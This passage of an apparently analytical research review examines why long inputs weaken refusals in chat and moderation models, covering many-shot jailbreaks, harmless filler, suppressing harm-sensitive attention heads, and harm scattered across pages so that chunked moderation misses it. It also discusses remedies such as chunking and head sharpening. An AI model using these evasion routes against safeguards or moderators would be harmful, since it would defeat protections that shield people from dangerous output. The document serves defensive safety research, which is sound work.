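The paper gives 63.5% as the undefended many-shot rate with 32 examples in one place and with 64 in another. The effect of position is too large for this inconsistency to matter much.

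The single refusal among dozens of compliant answers lowered attack success at every position, as learning from examples predicts. But it had fairly little effect at the start of the context and a clearly larger one at the end. If the model simply counted examples for and against compliance, the effect would be small at every position.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the refusal corrects the activations at the harmful request. In these open models, though, a refusal placed after the request can affect only the tokens that follow the refusal, including the decision token. It might affect them in at least two ways. The model's reply now comes straight after a refusal, so the model may keep refusing. Alternatively, the added example puts a harmful request right next to the decision token, where it is easy to attend to, and this may restore a harm signal that the long context had weakened.

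The second possibility would be a remedy for dilution, so the defence's success doesn't show that learning caused the original failure. Adding a harmful request with a compliant answer in the same position would help separate the two possibilities. If attack success stayed high, the defence must depend on the refusal itself, but if it fell, the nearby harmful request would be enough to produce the effect. The defence doesn't seem to make the model refuse everything, since Llama's refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

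### Harmless and meaningless examples

The strongest challenge to the learning account is Kim and colleagues' finding that harmful examples often weren't necessary for models to comply. They tested 2024 models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters and up to 128,000 tokens of context. They used 50 harmful requests that models had refused without any examples, and ran each test five times with the examples in a different order.

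| Filler | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, filling the same length | Depended mainly on length, not on the number of examples |
| 512 harmless questions with answers | Similar to harmful examples or higher, and higher at every length in the Llama models |
| One example repeated throughout | Higher than with varied harmful examples in the Llama models, especially if the example was harmless |
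| Essays by the programmer Paul Graham | Higher than with questions and answers in the Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2.5-72B |
| Meaningless Latin-like text | Similar to harmful examples or higher in the Llama models |

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor, which appears to support the dilution explanation. Harmless filler lowers the harmful share of the text, while harmful examples raise it, so dilution predicts the surprising result that filler works better than harmful examples at getting a model to comply.

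Their setup makes that conclusion much less secure. Every prompt in these tests began by telling the model to drop its safety restrictions. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction to be helpful instead, the models mostly resisted, although attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The results therefore show how filler changes the effect of another jailbreak, and are weaker evidence of what filler does alone.

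The opening instruction could also explain why attack success didn't rise steadily. With questions and answers as filler, attack success peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again close to 128,000. Diluting attention to the harmful request should, by itself, keep increasing compliance, but filler also dilutes attention to the instruction that tells the model to comply, which would reduce compliance. The two effects could dominate at different lengths.

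The late rise is hard to interpret too, because it occurs near the longest input the models accept, where they may also become worse at ordinary tasks. Kim and colleagues' GPT-4o judge mainly checked whether a model had accepted or refused the request, so their attack success rate is closer to a non-refusal rate, and a useless reply could count as a success.

Even harmless questions and answers show an assistant that answers every question, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this teaches models a general tendency to respond. This could explain the results with harmless dialogues, but not those with essays, which contain no assistant.

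Safety training may explain why harmful examples did relatively badly. According to Kim and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 reported training it to resist many-shot jailbreaking. A model with that training might treat a long series of harmful dialogues as a sign of an attack. As the learning account predicts, harmful examples made the version of Llama-3.1-8B from before instruction training more vulnerable, while harmless ones had little effect. In the trained version, the pattern reversed. Later training therefore seems able to suppress a model's ability to learn from examples while leaving it open to other kinds of filler.

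Kim and colleagues also disagree with Anil and colleagues about whether examples on a range of topics make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues found that they did, as one would expect if the model has to generalise to a new request. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage. They took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated theirs with models that had no safety training. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from unfamiliar examples.

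### Attention during many-shot attacks

Measuring attention doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the final request will receive less attention. Hu and colleagues found that masking an attack's text restored attention to the request, and the attacks they tested included many-shot prompts with eight examples.

Replacing the hidden text with placeholder tokens should have kept the input length roughly constant, so the loss of attention is distraction, not dilution in the strict sense. Something about real examples attracts more attention than placeholders do.

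In-context learning would also reduce attention to the request. To copy a pattern from examples, some heads have to attend to them, which leaves less weight for other tokens. The reduced attention to the request could cause the model to comply, or it could just be a side effect of attending to examples that teach it to comply. Researchers could test this by restoring the request's share of attention while keeping the heads' relative attention to the examples the same. If the model still complied, learning would be the better explanation.

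With only eight examples, the experiment also covers a much shorter context than most of those in the many-shot literature.

### Many-shot inputs and moderation models

Moderation models offer a cleaner comparison in one respect, because harmful examples should make an input easier for them to flag. The table compares how six models performed on the many-shot inputs in *LongGuard*, by Chen and colleagues, and on harmful passages in 16,384 words of Wikipedia text. The many-shot inputs had a median length of 21,120 words.

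| Model | Unsafe recall, many-shot inputs of all lengths | Unsafe recall, 16,384 words of mostly Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 100% | 62.8% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 99.7% | 74.4% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 80.6% | 14.1% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 75.6% | 21.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 75.0% | 15.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 50.1% |

Five of the six models did much better on the many-shot inputs, as dilution predicts. The two sets contain different harmful material, and some many-shot inputs are only about 4,000 words long, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A many-shot input also gives the model many chances to notice something harmful.

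YuFeng-XGuard is the exception because 88.1% of its outputs weren't valid verdicts. Length can't be the main reason, since only 0.18% of its outputs were invalid with 32,768 words of Wikipedia text. This is some of the clearest evidence that examples can have an effect that harmless filler doesn't, but the invalid outputs aren't a failure to recognise harm. When YuFeng-XGuard did produce a valid verdict, it was correct for 34 of 38 inputs.

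The invalid outputs also helped lower average recall from 93.3% on the shortest many-shot inputs to 39.4% on the longest, which had up to 58,004 words. YuFeng-XGuard must have caught at least 60% of the shortest inputs, because otherwise the average could not have reached 93.3% even if the other five models had caught everything. Its format failures therefore became much more common as the number of examples grew.

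But most of the fall came from LlamaGuard3 and the two NemotronGuard models, which can have caught only about 13% of the longest inputs on average. Some of their failures may also have been invalid outputs, especially for NemotronGuardV3, which produced many invalid outputs when the filler was Wikipedia text. LlamaGuard3 produced none with that filler, so it probably labelled many of the longest many-shot inputs safe.

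Learning from the examples explains those misses no better than dilution does. The examples show an assistant answering harmful questions, not a moderation model labelling them safe. A moderation model that copied them should start answering questions, which would produce invalid outputs rather than wrong verdicts. The length of the input itself seems a more likely cause, especially since recall also fell when copies of a single harmful passage filled the input.

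### Separating the two explanations

Comparing the success of the two kinds of attack on the same model doesn't identify the mechanism. Shah and colleagues, who tested chat models with long harmless text, also gave two of them many-shot prompts:

| Model | Attack success, harmless text | Attack success, many-shot examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.8% | 50.0% |

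In tests of 80 requests each, harmless text succeeded on 11 more requests than many-shot examples in Llama, but on 17 fewer in Gemini. These differences do not establish that Llama is more prone to dilution and Gemini to learning, because the prompts also differ in format, subject and the way they present the request. Llama's specific training against many-shot jailbreaking could explain its lower score on that attack, whatever causes its failures with harmless text. A many-shot prompt also adds length, attracts attention and demonstrates compliance, so its success rate can reflect several mechanisms at once.

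A better experiment would keep the final requests and total length the same and change only the text before the requests. Researchers could create four conditions by combining harmful or harmless questions with compliant or refusing answers, padding the refusals with neutral text to match the length of the compliant answers. A fifth condition would use plain prose. None of the prompts should include an instruction to ignore safety rules.

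If learning from examples causes the compliance, a context of harmful questions with compliant answers should produce the most compliance, and the same questions with refusals should produce less than plain prose does. If dilution is the cause, harmless text should weaken refusal the most, and changing compliant answers to refusals should make little difference. Both effects could occur, in which case the answers would matter but prose would still weaken refusal.

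Researchers would need to vary the number of examples separately from the length, as Kim and colleagues did in their tests with 128 to 2,048 examples. A matching set of harmless final requests would show whether a model had become more cautious in general or could no longer handle long inputs. Researchers could also measure both how the model represents the harmfulness of the final request and whether it refuses. Dilution should weaken the representation that reaches the decision token, whereas a model that had learned to comply could keep that representation intact and comply anyway because the assistant in the examples always did.

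## What else could explain the lost refusals?

Harmful requests could succeed in long inputs for at least four other reasons. A model might recognize the harm but not refuse, perform worse on any long input, lack safety training on long prompts, or fail to infer a harmful objective that no single passage states. Each explanation has good evidence, but most of it comes from short prompts or from tasks unrelated to safety. A fifth explanation, learning from examples in the input, doesn't apply when the surrounding text is plain harmless prose.

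The explanations make different predictions about a plainly stated harmful request in a long harmless text:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Attention dilution | The harm signal fades between the request and the decision token, and raising attention to the request restores it |
| Recognition without refusal | The harm signal stays strong at the decision token, but the refusal signal weakens |
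| Length itself | Performance on harmless tasks falls too, even if the model can't attend to the filler |
| Short safety training | Refusals return after safety training on long inputs |
| Failure to infer harm | Refusals hardly change, because the model has nothing to infer |

### Recognition without refusal

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that when a jailbreak works on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Llama-2-7B-Chat, some of the attention heads that respond to harm stop responding while others continue. They compared each model's activations on harmless requests, on harmful requests that it refused, and on the same harmful requests inside a jailbreak that succeeded. Because successes were rare, about 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. For each head in the earlier layers, they measured how much its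 output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |
| Respond to harm, similar under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Attack success after suppressing 8 of the weakened heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| Attack success after suppressing all of them | 99.5% | 83.7% |
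| Attack success after suppressing as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The last three rows come from plain harmful requests, which the intact models almost always refused. A loss in a few heads is therefore enough to make these models comply, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real attack works this way. More than 60% of the weakened heads are in the first four layers, while the heads that respond more strongly under attack are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

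Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks bypass a model's recognition of harm rather than erase it. Their internal measurements only partly support this. During successful attacks, average activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers was 72% of its level for refused requests in Llama-3 and 56% in Llama-2, so much of the signal was lost. The averages also use absolute values, so they count activity pointing away from refusal the same as activity pointing towards it.

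Their detection results are more convincing. They built a detector that reads a model's activations and needs no training, and compared it with classifying a prompt as harmful whenever the model refused it. Scores are F1 values averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, where 1 is perfect. On a set of jailbreak prompts called SALAD-Bench, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. Across ten datasets, the detector for Llama-3-8B scored 0.888, slightly above WildGuard's 0.880. These models' activations evidently separate many harmful prompts from harmless ones even when the models comply.

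However, the heads that stay active may be responding to the jailbreak rather than to the harm inside it. Yin and colleagues traced each head's activity back to individual words. The words added by the attack raised activity in these heads by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and lowered it by about as much in the weakened heads. The request's own words had similar effects on both types. Putting the same attack text around harmless requests would show whether these heads respond to the attack or to the harm. Encyclopedia text contains no such words, so these heads might have much less to respond to in a long harmless document.

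Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, measured harmfulness more directly, at the last token of the user's request. They used this to build a detector called Latent Guard and tested it on prompts that had jailbroken each model. It correctly classified these shares as harmful:

| Model | Optimised string | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
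|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The models usually still represented accepted requests as harmful, but persuasion often weakened that representation too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their representation of those requests as harmful hardly changed. Fine-tuning separates recognition from refusal more cleanly than the jailbreaks do because it leaves the requests unchanged.

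Neither team tested how these signals change as harmless filler grows, although Yin and colleagues' attacks included many-shot prompts. The refusal signal weakened during long puzzle reasoning in Qwen3-14B, but that experiment didn't measure harmfulness separately.

Dilution may also be the reason a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, in which case this isn't a competing explanation. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow a request, Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 to 17 points. Those tokens evidently help turn recognition into refusal. They come straight after the request in a short prompt, but thousands of tokens of filler may separate them from it in a long one. Dilution could weaken the harm signal across that distance, so that the model registers harm at the request but not at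 the decision token.

Measuring how clearly the model encodes harm at the request and at the decision token as filler grows would help separate the two explanations. If the decision token still encodes the harm clearly when refusals disappear, diluted attention to the request isn't the cause. If only the request still does, dilution is a plausible cause.

### Length itself

Long inputs make models worse at many ordinary tasks, so refusal may be just one of many abilities that decline with length. Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether length hurts performance even without distraction. They put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between, then masked the filler so the model couldn't attend to it. They used two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

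| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 points | 66.0% | −34.0 points |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Every score fell by at least 7.9 points, even though masked tokens add nothing to the sum used to normalize attention and so can neither dilute attention nor distract the model. With 30,000 tokens of visible essays as filler, Llama could copy out all the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2%, so failure to find the information wasn't the main problem either.

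Masking removes the filler's content but still leaves the question 30,000 positions away from the information. Both models use rotary encodings, so that gap can change the match scores. If the masked filler came before both the information and the question, the distances between the remaining tokens would be the same as in the short input, and the output should be almost identical. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a long gap, not of length in general. The gap could itself reduce attention to the information by lowering its scores relative to those of the question's words or the attention sink.

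In another test, Du and colleagues removed the gap by placing the information right before the question, with up to 30,000 spaces before both. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral. But dilution could explain this drop because the models could attend to the spaces, so each test rules out only one of the two explanations.

Spaces also turn out to be a harmful kind of filler. Liu, whose retrieval experiments found that masking neutral text did more damage than showing it, ran a similar comparison on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 4,096 tokens:

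| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0% |

Liu also reproduced the masking effect in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 11.3 to 17.7 points on MMLU with 7,500 or more masked tokens. Liu again attributes the loss to the unfamiliar gaps rather than ordinary length. That argument is stronger for retrieval than for reasoning, because Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens.

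The damage also varies between models. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved at mathematics.

None of these experiments measured refusal, and the evidence from harm detection points to the filler's content as the cause. Hiding the filler from moderation models raised their recall, and Chen and colleagues found that recall dropped much less when they replaced the filler with copies of the harmful passage. Harmless text also more than doubled the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled, which fits poorly with a general decline. If length damaged all the model's abilities equally, the model should have become worse at carrying out harmful requests too.

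Length alone could still explain the lost refusals if refusal is more fragile than the abilities a model needs to answer. A moderately long input might then stop the model from refusing before it impairs the model's ability to answer. Researchers could test this in a chat model by masking the filler around a harmful request, which keeps the input's length but prevents the model from attending to the filler. If the model still complied, length alone would be enough to prevent refusal, but if it refused again, the visible filler would be responsible.

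### Short safety training

Du and colleagues connect the losses they found to an explanation from earlier work, which is that some positions are much more common than others in training. Safety training may have the same weakness. If nearly all the harmful requests in it are short, a model may learn to refuse only when prompts are short. Safety tests might not reveal the problem, because they have mostly used short prompts too, as Hadeliya and colleagues point out.

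Good behaviour on short prompts doesn't guarantee good behaviour on long ones. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o were about equally safe without a document, but Llama was much less safe than GPT-4o with one. A difference in safety training on long inputs could explain this, but so could many other differences between the models.

Fine-tuning experiments test this more directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues, who created LongSafetyBench, later assembled 17,000 long safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens and trained six open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on them. In all six, the rate of safe responses on the benchmark rose by 3.4 to 15.1 points. The training examples called for free-form replies and the benchmark is multiple-choice, so the models couldn't have learned the format of the safe option directly from the training data.

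The most useful comparison trains models on the same questions and safe answers, with and without the long texts around them. Huang, Liu and colleagues ran it on two models, and also trained them on two standard short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They mixed all four kinds of safety data with general training on long inputs. The table shows safety on LongSafetyBench and on a set of short attack prompts from SALAD-Bench.

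| Safety data | Llama-3.1-8B, long inputs | Llama-3.1-8B, short attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, long inputs | Qwen2.5-7B, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 43.2% | 5.9% | 51.4% | 7.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 12.3% | 52.3% | 10.7% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 2.9% | 50.8% | 7.8% |
| New examples without the long texts | 50.4% | 13.8% | 59.1% | 14.7% |
| New examples with the long texts | 54.5% | 33.7% | 63.7% | 35.7% |

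Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long-input training can't replace long safety data, and the full examples did work best. But more than 60% of the improvement on long inputs remained when they removed the long texts, so most of the benefit came from the kind of question and answer or from the general training. The long texts added 4.1 points in Llama and 4.6 in Qwen, or roughly 40 to 50 questions out of 1,000.

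Adding the long texts improved safety on short attacks by about 20 points, far more than on long inputs. This is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because texts that mainly made long prompts familiar should have helped most with long prompts. Perhaps the models learned from them to notice harm surrounded by other text, which would also help with short attacks that wrap a request in a story or a set of instructions.

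Training also increased safe responses more than it increased recognition of harm. Across the six models, safe responses rose by an average of 7.7 points, and the share of answers that showed awareness of the harm rose by 3.9. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, awareness fell by 2.3 points while safe responses rose by 6.0. At least in that model, training seems to have changed the response to harm that the model already recognized.

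The gains varied by model on inputs longer than the 32,000 tokens used in training. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gained 15 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 1.4.

Better behaviour after safety training on long prompts is consistent with both this explanation and dilution. Training changes the queries and keys that determine attention, so it could repair dilution. As the earlier worked example showed, even a modest increase in a passage's lead can greatly increase its share of attention. Training could also teach a model to refuse on a weaker signal, or to treat long prompts like short ones, without changing its attention to the harmful passage. Comparing attention in the same heads before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities.

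One experiment separated the effect of unfamiliar length from that of dilution, though only for a detector. Ronchetti recovered most of kNNGuard's lost performance on long harmful prompts by comparing them with longer reference prompts. The model and its attention didn't change, so restored attention can't explain the recovery. The same fix helped much less with checking whether an answer agreed with a source passage, where AUROC rose only from 0.556 to 0.607 on passages of more than 1,000 tokens. Ronchetti attributes the remaining weakness to the final token holding only a diluted record of a long text. Detecting a single harmful passage in a long document may be more like this second task, because the verdict depends on a small part of the input, whereas signs of harm ran throughout the long harmful prompts.

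### Failure to infer the harm

Some harmful objectives become apparent only when a reader combines information from several parts of a text. A model could then attend to every relevant word and still not recognize the objective. Fu and colleagues tested this with the 15 models and 100 requests from their test of explicit requests in book text. They varied how much a model had to infer to recognize the objective, but kept the objective, the final question and the length the same. They counted a response as safe unless it fully achieved the harmful objective.

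The table averages three levels of inference. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Safe, explicit, 64,000 tokens | Safe, inferred, no book text | Safe, inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
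| Average of all 15 | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Most of the failures appear without any book text, so dilution by filler can't explain them. With no filler, every model was safe on all 100 explicit requests, but the average safety rate fell to 55% when models had to infer the objective.

Adding 64,000 tokens of book text lowered the average by another 13 points, compared with 5 points for explicit requests. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that length does more damage when a model has to infer the harm. The two drops are hard to compare because the safe rate for explicit requests started near 100%. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal follows a bell curve across requests. Weakening the signal enough to lower a safe rate from 55% to 42% would lower a rate of 99.5% only to about 98.8%. By that standard the 5-point drop for explicit requests is large,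 although Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of it. When the harm had to be inferred, the added length made twelve models less safe and two safer, and GPT-4o mini barely changed.

Trouble combining the information doesn't explain most of the failures. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B matching texts with a harmless objective, and it worked out that objective in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. At the hardest level and 64,000 tokens, it worked out the harmless objective every time but responded safely to the harmful one only 40% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern.

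In the same control, when the text stated a harmless objective explicitly, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 95% without book text to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Some of its safe responses to explicit harmful requests at that length may therefore have come from overlooking the request rather than refusing it.

More reasoning helped. With 64,000 tokens of book text, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely to inferred harm 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. To see why, Fu and colleagues classified GPT-OSS-20B's responses at 16,000 tokens:

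| Reasoning effort | Safe | Didn't identify the harm | Warned about the harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, failed recognition was the main problem, and most of the improvement came from fixing it. But in a tenth to a fifth of cases, the model identified the harm and helped anyway. This is direct evidence that a model can recognize harm in a long input and still not refuse, which the studies of jailbroken activations lack.

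The benefit of reasoning didn't extend to s1-32B, which complied more often the longer it reasoned. Extra reasoning adds tokens whether it helps or hurts, so dilution alone can't predict its effect. The content of the reasoning probably matters more. A model can use its reasoning to state a scattered objective in one place near the reply, but reasoning about a harmless puzzle only moves the reply further from the request.

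Safety training protected less reliably when the model had to infer the harm than when the request stated it. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 2025 reasoning model. Both responded safely to every explicitly harmful request, up from 72% for the original. When they had to infer the harm, they responded safely 82% and 55% of the time, up from 34%. However, they also refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts in a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original, so part of the gain may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

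Failure to infer harm can't explain the lost refusals in tests where the request is stated plainly or the harmful passage is left intact. Most of the evidence for dilution comes from such tests. Dilution is harder to apply to inferred harm because no single passage contains the objective, so the usual measure of attention to a harmful passage doesn't work. It could still contribute to the losses that appear as book text grows. Safety heads might give the scattered pieces little attention if each looks fairly harmless, while retrieval heads collect enough information to answer the question. Measuring both kinds of head on the matched harmful and harmless texts would test this.

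## Does restoring attention or cutting the input restore detection?

Cutting a long input into short pieces restores most of the detection that moderation models lose, and sharpening attention in selected heads restores a smaller part. Sharpening is the better test of whether lost attention is the cause, because cutting also makes the text shorter and more like the models' training data. In chat models, sharpening makes about half of successful jailbreaks fail, but possibly for reasons unrelated to restored attention.

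### Judging the input in pieces

Chen and colleagues tried both remedies on the six moderation models whose attention they had measured, without retraining them. Chunked detection splits the input into non-overlapping pieces of 64 to 512 words. The model judges each piece separately, and the whole input counts as unsafe if any piece does. Head sharpening keeps the input whole but lowers the softmax temperature in the attention heads that most consistently favor the harmful passage over the filler.

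The scores below are F1 for the unsafe class, averaged over the six models. F1 combines recall and precision, and 100 is perfect. Each remedy uses one fixed setting, the one that performed best at 32,768 words.

| Remedy | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| Chunking into 256-word pieces | 81.7 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| Sharpening 10% of heads, temperature 0.5 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 56.2 |

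Without a remedy, the models lose 42.5 points between the shortest and longest inputs. Chunking recovers 89% of that loss and sharpening 38%.

The best setting varies with length, so Chen and colleagues also built a routing table for each model. It picks a setting according to the input's length and whether the text is a prompt or a reply, and it can also choose to change nothing. The model first judges the input in the normal way, and the remedy runs only if the verdict isn't "unsafe". The team fitted the tables on 70% of the passages in their main benchmark, then tested them on the rest and on four other sets:

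| Test set | Measure | No remedy | Routed chunking | Routed sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Unsafe recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Harmful requests in model-written text | Unsafe recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Chatbot replies in Wikipedia text | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Reasoning-model outputs in Wikipedia text | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

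The average gains are 21.8 points for chunking and 12.6 for sharpening. Routing contributes little to the chunking gain, since the best single chunking setting already gains 20.4 points.

The many-shot result shows why chunking is a poor test of dilution. Many-shot inputs contain little harmless filler, yet chunking raised recall to 100% in all six models, even YuFeng-XGuard, whose outputs had mostly been invalid. Chunking evidently fixes failures that dilution didn't cause. It raises the harmful share of the text in a piece, but it also removes any effect of length and gives the model an input of a familiar size.

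Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied the harmful share of the input without changing its length in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked six chat models to translate inputs of about 1,000 tokens, each made of ten short texts. Some were copies of one hateful text and the rest were harmless. When the hateful share fell from 100% to 10%, the rate of harmful translations rose by 49 percentage points in Gemma, 34 in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3 and 32 in GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused at any share, and Vicuna's outputs became unstable.

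This supports the idea that the share of hateful text matters even in a short input, at least in these models from 2023 and 2024. But a higher share also meant more copies of that text, so the models had more chances to detect it. A model might also reasonably translate a mostly harmless document more readily.

Chu and colleagues tested chunking too. They placed each of 94 hateful texts among three news articles, making inputs of roughly 1,100 words. A moderation system screened each input before a chat model translated it. The table gives the share of texts for which GPT-5.2 still produced a harmful translation.

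| Moderation system | Hateful text alone | Among news articles | Among news articles, judged in 300-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Chunking helped in every case but didn't always restore the original level of detection. One possible reason is that a fixed cut every 300 words can split a hateful text in two, or leave part of it in a chunk with harmless news.

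### False alarms and harm spread across pieces

Chunking's main drawback is false alarms, because wrongly flagging any one piece flags the whole input. On the main benchmark in *LongGuard*, routed chunking lowered average safe recall from 83.1% to 70.6%. Routed sharpening lowered it to 78.1%.

False alarms become more common as the number of pieces grows. With 256-word pieces and no routing, Chen and colleagues found false alarms on 14.2% of safe 256-word inputs, which form one piece, and on 45.4% of safe 32,768-word inputs, which form 128. With 64-word pieces, the rate for 32,768-word inputs was 75.5%.

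Most of the individual pieces don't set off false alarms. If the inserted passage sets one off 14.2% of the time at either length, each of the other 127 pieces needs only about a 0.36% chance of doing so to produce the overall false alarm rate of 45.4%. But moderation models had already screened this text, so it is unusually clean. If each piece of an ordinary document had an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, 72% of 128-piece documents would have at least one.

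False alarms also inflate recall, because an unsafe input counts as caught even when the model flags the wrong piece. The average F1 and precision scores imply that recall on the main benchmark rose from roughly 54% to 84% with routed chunking. If the models had instead read the input whole and lowered their threshold for "unsafe" until they produced as many false alarms as chunking did, recall would have risen to about 69%, assuming harm scores for safe and unsafe inputs follow bell curves of equal width. So about half of the gain could come from flagging more inputs of every kind, and the other half requires being better at telling unsafe inputs from safe ones. The many-shot set contains no safe inputs, so its perfect recall can't be used to separate these two effects.

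Chunking can also miss harm that no single piece contains. If one page of a document names a chemical, another gives a quantity and a third describes a target, each page may look harmless. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a moderation model, makes the general point that many risks emerge only across long documents or conversations. Chunking can likewise miss the scattered objectives that chat models often failed to infer in Fu and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues' results don't show how often chunking misses such harm, because their main benchmark inserts each harmful passage whole.

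Smaller pieces make the problem worse because they cut more passages in two and leave less context for judging each part. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks a chatbot's reply sentence by sentence as the model writes it, argues that judging token-level fragments gives unstable decisions. Larger or overlapping pieces reduce badly placed cuts, but they can't bring together evidence from opposite ends of a book. Routing offers some protection because the model first judges the whole input.

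That first judgement adds to the computation. At 32,768 words, routed chunking processed 2.94 times as many tokens as a single ordinary check, and routed sharpening 1.76 times as many. Routed sharpening uses more tokens because the model has to read most inputs a second time; sharpening itself adds none. Sharpening also requires access to the model's attention, so it works only on open models.

### Sharpening selected heads

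Sharpening relies on the selected heads already scoring the harmful passage higher than the filler, so no one has to mark the passage. In the earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied attention to a passage that had been marked.

The gain from sharpening grows with length, as it should if dilution is responsible. With 10% of heads at a temperature of 0.5, it is 1 point at 256 words, 14 at 4,096 and 16 at 32,768. More sharpening isn't always better, though:

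| Temperature, 10% of heads | F1 at 256 words | F1 at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 82.7 | 40.2 |
| 0.7 | 84.1 | 52.7 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 82.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 48.6 |

As in retrieval, a very low temperature may focus an attention head on the wrong token or move the model too far from its training temperature of 1.

Routed sharpening helped some models far more than others. Averaged over the five test sets, it raised the scores of NemotronGuardV2 and NemotronGuardV3 by 28.1 and 26.8 points, but those of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen by only 1.3 and 1.6. The two Nemotron models account for 73% of the six models' combined gain.

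Some of the improvement probably comes from repairing invalid outputs. On the reasoning-model outputs, routed sharpening raised safe recall from 75.2% to 84.2%, even though routing never overturns an "unsafe" verdict. Some models probably gave an invalid output for a safe text at first, which counts as an error, and then gave a valid "safe" verdict after sharpening. The same repair would raise recall on unsafe texts without making the models better at recognizing harm. Both Nemotron models produced many invalid outputs in the main benchmark.

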